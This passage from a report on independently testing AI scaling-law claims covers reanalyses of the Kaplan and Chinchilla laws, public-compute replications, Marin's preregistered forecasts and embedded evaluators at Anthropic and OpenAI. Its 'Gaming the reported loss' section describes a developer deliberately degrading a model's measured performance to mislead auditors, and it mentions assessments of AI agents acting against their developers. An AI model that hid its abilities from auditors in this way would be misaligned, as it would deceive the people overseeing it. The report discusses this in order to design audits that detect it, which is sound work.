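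DeepMind did not know why OpenAI had reached a different answer, but suspected the cause was the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. Developers usually lower the learning rate as a run progresses, and OpenAI had not matched this schedule to the length of each run.

Porian and colleagues tested that explanation and found it accounted for little of the gap. They came from Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and analyzed more than 900 training runs on two public datasets. They first copied OpenAI's choices, then corrected them one at a time. The table shows the exponent for the best number of parameters at each stage. OpenAI's own figure was 0.88 before it adjusted for batch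 size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates.

| Change to the setup | OpenWebText2 data | RefinedWeb data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choices | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

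The last layer turns a model's internal values into a probability for each possible token. OpenAI's team left this layer out of its compute figures, which matters most for small models. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving it out would understate compute by about 10% for the largest and 90% for the smallest.

OpenAI trained every model with about 1.6 billion tokens of warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. For small models, the warmup was at least as long as the best training run, so they had to train on extra data to get past it. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, and made the amount of data needed seem to grow slowly with scale. OpenAI's batches were also too large for small models, whose best runs lasted only a few hundred updates.

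The study's 900 runs used at most about 2.6e19 FLOP each, or 2.3e22 FLOP in total, which would cost about $32,000 at the same rates. Chips were slower in 2020, but a shortage of compute was probably not what kept academics from finding OpenAI's mistake before DeepMind did. They would have needed to know which of many reasonable-looking choices to question. Tuning was also a large part of the work, using about as much compute as the runs for one fit.

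Porian and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to compare their results with Chinchilla, which used about 23,000 times as much compute as their largest budget. They also used a newer architecture and public stand-ins for the companies' private data. They showed that OpenAI's choices are enough to produce its exponent, which is strong evidence about the cause but does not repeat the original experiment. Their results on the two datasets agreed closely, so the private data are unlikely to have been responsible.

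Pearce and Song (2024) put more weight on how OpenAI counted parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, they simulated DeepMind's study with small models, left out the embedding parameters as OpenAI had done, and got exponents close to OpenAI's. They attribute much of the disagreement to this combination, whereas counting the last layer closed only about 40% to 50% of the gap in Porian's experiments. The two studies started from different versions of OpenAI's exponent, so these shares aren't directly comparable. Both studies support DeepMind's law and trace OpenAI's error to choices that distort small runs more than large ones.

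Researchers have largely settled the exponents, but they are still trying to improve the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines the form of OpenAI's law with DeepMind's exponents. When fitted to a limited selection of runs, the combined formula had about a sixth of the error of DeepMind's on the farthest extrapolation. With the full set of runs, the two had almost the same error.

### An error in the Chinchilla paper

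Without training any models, a team at Epoch AI found a mistake in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al.). DeepMind had estimated its scaling law in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The third, which fitted the formula L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q to DeepMind's losses, implied a ratio of about 70.

DeepMind had published the losses only as colored dots on a chart. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs from the chart's graphics file. Each dot's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its color, matched to the scale beside the chart, gave the loss to within about 0.01. The main fit left out five of the recovered runs because those models had very little data for their size and unusually high losses.

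| Quantity | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| E, the loss that compute can't remove | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| p, the exponent for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| q, the exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best ratio of tokens to parameters, at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 |

The refit therefore supports DeepMind's advice but rejects its formula, which makes loss forecasts too optimistic. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the predicted loss is 1.92 with DeepMind's constants and 1.97 with the refitted ones. For a model with 910 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 1e26 FLOP, the predictions are 1.80 and 1.88.

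The clearest warning sign was DeepMind's narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide from their reconstructed data. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so DeepMind would have needed around 600,000 runs to justify an interval that narrow, and it probably had fewer than 500.

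The cause was that DeepMind's fitting program averaged the misfit over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. To estimate uncertainty, the team had refitted the formula to many random samples of the runs and measured how much the constants varied. The program stopped early on these samples too, so the constants barely moved from their starting guesses and looked extremely precise. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this after Epoch AI published its first version.

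Rounding made the published formula less accurate. DeepMind's paper gave the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large. With the unrounded constants, DeepMind's formula fits much better, though still significantly worse than Epoch AI's.

This is about as much as reanalysis can achieve. It corrected an influential result at almost no cost, and DeepMind's cooperation made it possible to confirm a plausible diagnosis. Like any reanalysis, though, it could not check the published losses or show whether the same law would hold for other data. The discovery also involved some luck, because a chart saved as an ordinary image would have been much harder to read precisely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original method and results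 and found DeepMind's advice on dividing compute robust.

### The image-text study on JUWELS Booster

The clearest case of a developer's result being tested on public compute is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with captions. It can then classify an image by choosing the category name that fits it best, without training on labeled examples of those categories. OpenAI released several trained models but not the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train them.

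In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained a series of similar models on public data. The team, led from LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, kept OpenAI's architectures and most of its training recipe. It did most of the training on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer at Jülich, with time provided by Germany's Gauss Centre for Supercomputing. Some runs used a cluster belonging to Stability AI. The largest used 1,520 A100s at once, equal in peak speed to about 480 H100s. The German research ministry partly funded two of the researchers.

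The team varied model size, dataset size (from 80 million to 2.3 billion pairs) and training length. It then fitted a power law, error = β·C^α, to the best models at each level of compute and did the same for OpenAI's released models. The table gives α, with the reduction in error from ten times more compute in parentheses.

| Task | Trained on OpenAI's data | Trained on LAION's data |
|---|---|---|
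| Classifying photos from ImageNet | −0.16 (31%) | −0.11 (22%) |
| Classifying harder variants of ImageNet | −0.24 (42%) | −0.13 (26%) |
| Matching images and captions from MS-COCO | −0.05 (11%) | −0.08 (17%) |
| Matching images and captions from Flickr30K | −0.10 (21%) | −0.19 (35%) |

Both sets of models improved steadily with compute, so the study supports the general claim that this kind of model scales well. The rates of improvement were very different, though. Models trained on OpenAI's dataset gained more from compute at classification, and those trained on LAION's gained more at matching.

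Cherti and colleagues think the training data caused the difference, and their evidence is fairly good. The architectures were the same, and the main remaining difference in the recipe, their larger batch size, changed the scores by only 0.2% to 0.5% in control experiments. Their explanation is also plausible because LAION had used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to filter its pairs, keeping those whose image and caption seemed to match, which may have made the data especially good for matching tasks.

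The comparison is weakest on OpenAI's side. The team had only three sizes of OpenAI model and could not train others because the data were private. An exponent based on three points is rough, especially when each point also reflects whatever tuning OpenAI did. To show that the data were responsible, the team would have needed to train the same models on OpenAI's pairs, which more time on JUWELS Booster would not have made possible.

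Compute did limit the study in other ways. The team could do only a few runs with its two largest architectures and could not tune them fully. With 3 billion or 13 billion training examples, counting repeats, the smaller models did no better with 2 billion distinct pairs than with 400 million. The larger dataset was clearly better only in the longest runs, which used 34 billion examples. A tester with a smaller compute award might have stopped at 13 billion and concluded that more data didn't help.

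The larger models also had sudden jumps in loss during training. The researchers tried a lower learning rate and several other remedies before switching to a different 16-bit number format solved the problem. If they had given up earlier, they might have wrongly attributed this numerical fault to the scaling law.

### Apertus and OLMo

Later public runs were much larger, but their purpose was to produce useful models. Swiss researchers trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus on the Alps supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens for each. They released the code, the data pipeline and checkpoints from different stages of training. By the 6ND formula, the larger version took about 6.3e24 FLOP, more than ten times as much as Chinchilla.

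The checkpoints let anyone measure how loss fell during training, but two models are too few to fit a scaling law with three unknown constants, let alone test its forecast on a run left out of the fit. Training six smaller models with the same recipe, at budgets from 1e21 to 3e23 FLOP in roughly threefold steps, would have added about 4.4e23 FLOP in total, or 7% of the compute for the 70-billion-parameter model.

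The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are similarly open, and the institute is preparing to train larger ones. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new open software for training mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters. The software would save a public team much of the engineering needed to train such a model, though it does not itself test any scaling claim.

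### Marin's published forecasts

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, comes closer to a proper test because it publishes its forecasts before the results are known, along with the code and data recipes that others need to check them. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for a nonprofit called Open Athena. Marin uses its own recipes, so its results can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic got something wrong.

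Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes Delphi, a series of scaling runs from 3e18 to 1e23 FLOP. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 300 times less compute than the run. On the invented curve used earlier, a 0.2% error in loss at that point corresponds to about 8% of the compute. If forecasts were reliably this accurate, a tester with the developer's recipe could detect even a modest misstatement of training compute.

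Later forecasts were less precise. In spring 2026, Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252. The actual loss was slightly lower, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts it within 1% of the forecast. Accuracy within 1% is too rough for an audit, because a 1% error in the loss can correspond to about 50% more compute on the same invented curve.

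The 129-billion-parameter run also provides a public comparison of two recipes. Hall reports that the new recipe was 6.7 times as fast as Delphi's in theory but 3.6 times as fast in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. Part of an algorithmic gain can disappear when the new design uses the hardware less efficiently, so a developer that quotes only the theoretical figure may greatly overstate how much time or money its recipe saves.

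Marin's biggest run finished pretraining on November 5, 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so it took about 2.5e24 FLOP. Before the run was far along, the team used runs 300 times smaller to predict the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of text prediction, and published the prediction. In September, Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions".

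Even a final score very close to that forecast would be an imperfect test of the scaling law. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the prediction a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. The team changed the data mixture partway through, among other things. A worse score than predicted would count against the scaling law, but a better one could mean that the changes helped, that the law was too pessimistic, or both. A public test should fix the recipe at the start, or train a small comparison series with and without each change.

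Marin also selects recipes partly because they scale predictably. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, explains that the project stayed close to the designs of two earlier models to avoid a failed run. Those models, the 129-billion-parameter model and a 67-billion-parameter one called Snowball, had finished within 1% of their target losses without sudden jumps. This was a sensible way to use a large gift of compute, but it means Marin's success shows only that predictable recipes exist. Frontier developers may accept less predictable recipes in return for better models.

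Marin's 32-billion-parameter training run in 2025 was less predictable. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the model trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.2e24 FLOP. The team had reused most of the recipe from a successful 8-billion-parameter model, but Marin reports that the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps and the team had to change the architecture during training. The finished model beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 evaluations, but it no longer used the same recipe at a larger scale.

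Preparation helped the 2026 run go more smoothly. In a small experiment (9e18 FLOP), Dial's team found that raising one learning rate by 20% increased the largest jump in the training signal from about 6 times its typical size to about 60 times. The team fixed the cause before the large run. After moving its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's, it also found a calculation error that appeared only on GPUs, in about one run in ten. A public tester who moves a developer's recipe to a different machine should expect similar problems and set aside time for them. Marin allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. It had also grown from one full-time employee to ten.

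None of this compute came from an ordinary public program. Google donated time on its TPU chips for the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. For the 535-billion-parameter run, the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife paid for the use of 768 Nvidia GB200 chips. This is an awkward source of funding for a scaling test because Nvidia has a commercial interest in scaling. The public logs reduce the concern because they would make it hard for a donor to hide a bad result.

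A government could easily have paid for the 2.5e24 FLOP instead, which would cost about $3.5 million at the rates used earlier. That is a quarter more than the value of the largest British open access award.

### Whether compute or disclosure was the bigger obstacle

| Test | Largest amount of compute | What testers had | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues on OpenAI's and DeepMind's laws | About 2.6e19 FLOP per model | Published methods and many settings, but private data | Finding which choices mattered; compute for confirming the result at large scale |
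| Besiroglu and colleagues on DeepMind's formula | No training | A chart showing some of the losses | Disclosure |
| Cherti and colleagues on CLIP | Up to 1,520 A100s at once | Finished models and the architecture, but private data | Disclosure; compute for more large runs |
| Apertus | About 6.3e24 FLOP | Its own open recipe | No full scaling series |
| Marin | About 2.5e24 FLOP | Its own open recipes | Compute for going further; changes during the largest run |

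When outsiders tested a company's result, missing information limited them more often than compute did. Epoch AI needed the original losses, and the Jülich team needed OpenAI's images and captions. Porian and colleagues didn't need private data because they were studying method, and OpenAI had described its warmup, batch size and way of counting compute in enough detail to imitate. They also released their own runs, which Li and colleagues later reused.

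Teams on open projects, by contrast, already have the recipe, so the size of their largest run depends mainly on how much compute they can get. Apertus, the largest run in the table, used about a sixteenth of 1e26 FLOP.

This comparison probably understates how much compute matters, because outsiders attempt only the tests they can afford. Nobody has repeated a frontier run and found that only the recipe was missing. Disclosure has also worsened since the successful tests. DeepMind's chart gave compute and model size for hundreds of runs, and OpenAI's 2020 paper gave enough detail for others to find its mistake four years later. OpenAI released its 2026 losses without compute figures, so Epoch AI's method would not work on them.

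## Pairing public compute with access to developers' data and models

An outsider with plenty of compute but without the developer's recipe tests a different training process from the one described in the developer's claim. Suppose a developer reports a loss of 1.826 at 1e26 FLOP, as on the invented curve used earlier. A public team spends $140 million on a run of the same size, but its own recipe is only a third as efficient, so it gets a loss of 1.848. The team can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or just has better methods, and more chips wouldn't help it find out. It needs something from the developer, and what it needs depends on where the test takes place and how much the public is willing to accept from the developer without checking.

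### The developer's recipe on a public machine

In the most direct arrangement, the developer hands over its code, settings and data mixture, and a public program supplies the chips and a team, which trains a scaling series from, say, 1e21 to 1e24 FLOP. The developer deposits the losses from its own small runs beforehand, and the two sides compare results once the series is complete. The team can also train an open recipe at the same sizes to measure how much more efficient the private one is.

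If the losses agree, the developer reported its small runs honestly and the recipe works on someone else's machine. But this is weak evidence about the frontier run, because some improvements grow with scale. The developer could also hand over an older or simplified recipe. To prevent this, it could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its files before the large run starts. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so the public team could later confirm that it had received the same files. The team would still need the developer's logs to know that the large run used those files.

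The data are hard to move because a frontier dataset contains tens of trillions of tokens, some of them licensed or private. A run of 1e24 FLOP needs only about 1.8 trillion tokens, so the developer could send a random sample. The sample would keep the proportions of the mixture but could hide the effect of repeating data, because a large run may have to reuse its scarcest data several times while a small run can use fresh text throughout.

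No developer is known to have let outsiders run a frontier recipe this way. The closest proposal is Davidson's, which is to publish results from new recipes trained at the previous year's scale. He wants to find out whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, when new algorithms would no longer benefit from ever larger runs. A public machine could do the same training if it had enough capacity for the previous year's scale. If the largest run were 1e25 FLOP, it would take about a seventh of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, but a 1e26 FLOP run would need more than a full year of it.

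### Forecasts lodged before the run

A developer can keep its recipe secret and still let outsiders test its forecasts. Before a frontier run, it deposits the following with a third party:

- the losses from its small runs and the formula it fitted to them;
- its forecast for the large run, with a range of error;
- the compute it plans to use;
- the text on which it will measure the loss.

When the run ends, the third party measures the final checkpoint's loss, redoes the fit and publishes the comparison. The experiment is the developer's own run, so the public pays for almost none of it. An accurate forecast would show that small runs predicted this large one, but not that anyone else could get the same result. It would also avoid the doubts about timing that surround OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

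A developer could cheat by lodging forecasts only for runs it felt sure about, so the rule would have to cover every run above a certain size, including abandoned ones. The developer could also keep training until the loss reached the forecast, so the deposit has to include the planned compute. Honest mid-run changes to the recipe are harder to deal with, as Marin's largest run showed. The third party could ask for a new forecast after each change, but later forecasts would be easier to get right.

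Marin publishes its forecasts in advance, but no frontier developer is known to lodge its forecasts with a third party. Outsiders have made their own. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how AI agents will score on benchmarks. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability. The team backtested the methods by applying them to older models and checking the predictions against newer ones. Backtesting is a reasonable substitute for a forecast made at the time, but the forecasters already know the results when they choose their methods, and it tests their formula rather than the developer's.

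### METR inside Anthropic

A developer that won't release its training recipe can still admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and data and then publish their findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this on safety grounds, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. A similar argument applies to scaling claims, since a finished model gives only one point on a scaling curve.

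METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the closest case so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

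METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up but said this was substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

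No public supercomputer could have produced that last finding, because it depends on how much compute Anthropic used and when. The finding took about half a person-year of work. It also bears on Anthropic's own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research. The threshold applies only if AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, could plausibly be responsible.

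Access also showed that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same document put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

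There is some evidence that METR will criticize a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about model use. Anthropic gave METR access again afterwards. But METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, as Bot Mutiny notes. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

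The main weakness was that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. It removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would stop the acceleration. Readers have to take that finding largely on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

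Outsiders have tried to do so with the little that METR could publish. dprkay redrew the capability chart and found that it fits a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This is compatible with a real acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's. More public compute would not settle the matter, though Anthropic's internal data might.

Anthropic also controlled the scope of the work. It had planned to let METR check how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

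Redaction has mattered less on other subjects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. Scaling is probably harder to report on openly because the evidence for a scaling claim is often itself a trade secret.

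### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, four organizations that study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for secure on-site work, conflicts of interest and publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Depending on the project, assessors may see checkpoints, source code and training data. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can sample its checkpoints and the model's attempts at tasks. It will look for misbehavior, but the same material could show how scores rose with the number of training steps.

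The other terms would severely limit a scaling test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which OpenAI approves the staff and pays for the compute. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under such a rule, an assessor could not publicly confirm the loss of 0.732 that OpenAI reported for its unreleased model. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will tell the public which of its access requests OpenAI declined.

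Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes that, in return, they have a right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of the work. That right is valuable because readers who know what the assessors could not see can discount their conclusions accordingly.

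OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that nobody had access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

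Embedded testers checking a scaling claim would begin with the logs, which show how many chips the run used and for how long. They could then train models at several sizes of their choice, using the developer's recipe and chips. They could also randomly pick saved checkpoints from the frontier run, retrain a short stretch from each, and see whether the loss fell as recorded. Repeating 1% of a 1e26 FLOP run takes 1e24 FLOP, or about 690,000 GPU-hours, which OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have completed in 24 minutes.

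This would be strong evidence about the stretches the testers repeated. It could still miss compute that the developer used elsewhere, for instance on an earlier model whose outputs became training data. To find it, the testers would have to trace the training back to the first random parameters and ask where every dataset came from.

Nobody outside could repeat such a test, which is a drawback even if the evaluators are excellent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a developer released the recipe for just the smallest runs, another team could use public compute to repeat them and compare the results with the evaluators'.

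### One held-out dataset for every developer

OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves that outsiders can't compare, because each company used its own text and units. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, regard this as a minor problem. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they argue that a third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for all frontier companies.

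The third party would collect text written after the models' training data ended and keep it secret. Each developer would either let the third party query its base model for probabilities or test the model in a sealed environment on its own machines. The third party would report the loss per character to correct for different tokenizers. It would also have to replace the text regularly in case a developer kept a copy, and score a few models on both the old and new text so that results from the two could be compared.

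Ten million tokens should be enough. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2, the random error in their average is about 0.0006. The real error would be somewhat larger, since neighboring tokens are not independent.

Making the dataset is probably as easy as Larsen and colleagues suggest, but getting access to every base model is not. Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures, which is encouraging, though he has not committed Anthropic to this one. Companies would also argue over the choice of text, because one that trains mostly on code would want more code in the test. The third party would need audited compute figures as well to test a scaling claim.

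### Gaming the reported loss

A developer that wants its model to score well could train it on text resembling the test. If rules limited how low a model's loss could be, a developer might instead make its model look worse than it is, as with the model that never writes the letter Z. Larsen and colleagues use the same example and expect subtler versions.

One such version would divide the probability of a particular token by 1,000 wherever it is the correct answer. If that token makes up one in every 500 tokens of the test, the average loss rises by ln(1,000)/500, or about 0.014. On the invented curve, a model trained with 1e26 FLOP would then appear to have been trained with only half as much, though users might hardly notice the difference.

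Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training algorithms and datasets, and possibly to briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden. In the example above, brief training on ordinary text should restore the missing token. The auditors could also look for tokens with suspiciously high losses.

Some changes would be hard to classify. A developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could improve the product while raising the ordinary loss. It might also add data that worsen the loss in a way a short training pass can't reverse. Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, but they think people would notice the worst cases and could then amend the standard. That is plausible for companies that have agreed to let auditors read their code. Without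 such an audit, a loss figure is weak evidence once money or regulation depends on it.

### How much public compute each arrangement needs

These estimates assume a frontier model with 910 billion parameters that took 1e26 FLOP to train. Measuring its loss on 10 million tokens takes 1.8e19 FLOP, and the auditors' extra training pass covers a billion tokens.

| Arrangement | Public compute | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Does it replace a $280 million test? |
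|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's recipe on a public machine, up to 1e24 FLOP | 1.4 million GPU-hours, half of it for the largest run | $2.8 million | No, but it saves the cost of searching for a recipe |
| Forecast lodged in advance | 13 GPU-hours to measure the final loss | About $25 | Yes, for whether small runs predicted this large one |
| Outside staff on the developer's machines | None, if the developer supplies the chips | Salaries only | Yes, for how much compute the run took |
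| Shared held-out dataset | 13 GPU-hours per model, plus 3,800 for the extra training pass | About $7,600 per model | Only for comparing losses |

The last three are cheap because the developer has already paid for the frontier run. Staff would cost far more than chips, and the public side would need people who could understand a frontier developer's code.

Access can't replace a large budget when nobody has done the necessary run. To find out how much of a new model's advantage at 1e26 FLOP comes from its recipe, someone has to train a model with the old recipe at that scale too. A developer has little commercial reason to do this, so there may be no record for an embedded evaluator to inspect. The run would cost about $140 million wherever it took place. A government that wanted evidence without relying on a developer's cooperation would also need its own large run, and would have to use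 an open recipe.

### Why developers refuse

Developers' main objection is that rivals would benefit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and gives this as a reason for sharing it with evaluators instead of the public. The objection is serious for scaling claims, because a well-documented recipe could save a competitor months of experiments.

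A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. On December 4, the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused, saying the material could speed up other developers' work, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing material do not rule out sharing it confidentially, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

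Byrne has the better argument. Disclosure harms a company's competitive position when rivals see the material, and a committee or regulator can read it without publishing it. A few more readers would also make it more likely that someone catches an evaluator's mistake. Delayed public release might work better than permanent secrecy, since a recipe loses much of its commercial value once the company has replaced it.

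Security is another reason to refuse, because every additional organization with access is another target for thieves. The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

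Keeping the secrets on the developer's premises addresses most of this concern. Neither lodging forecasts nor sharing a dataset requires the recipe to leave. Running the recipe on a public machine is much riskier, particularly if hundreds of other projects use that machine. A developer could reasonably refuse to send its current recipe there, but would have a weaker case for withholding a recipe it no longer uses.

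Finally, the results themselves could speed up AI development. If testers reported that a secret recipe was three times as efficient as an open one, other companies would know such a gain was possible and might look harder for it. To limit this risk, the testers could publish only whether the developer's claim held up. If the developer had already announced the gain, confirming it would make rivals more confident that it was real but wouldn't show them how to achieve it.

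A developer allowed to redact for any of these reasons could also hide an embarrassing result. Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A public program could require the same terms for any joint test and have someone other than the developer decide disputed redactions.
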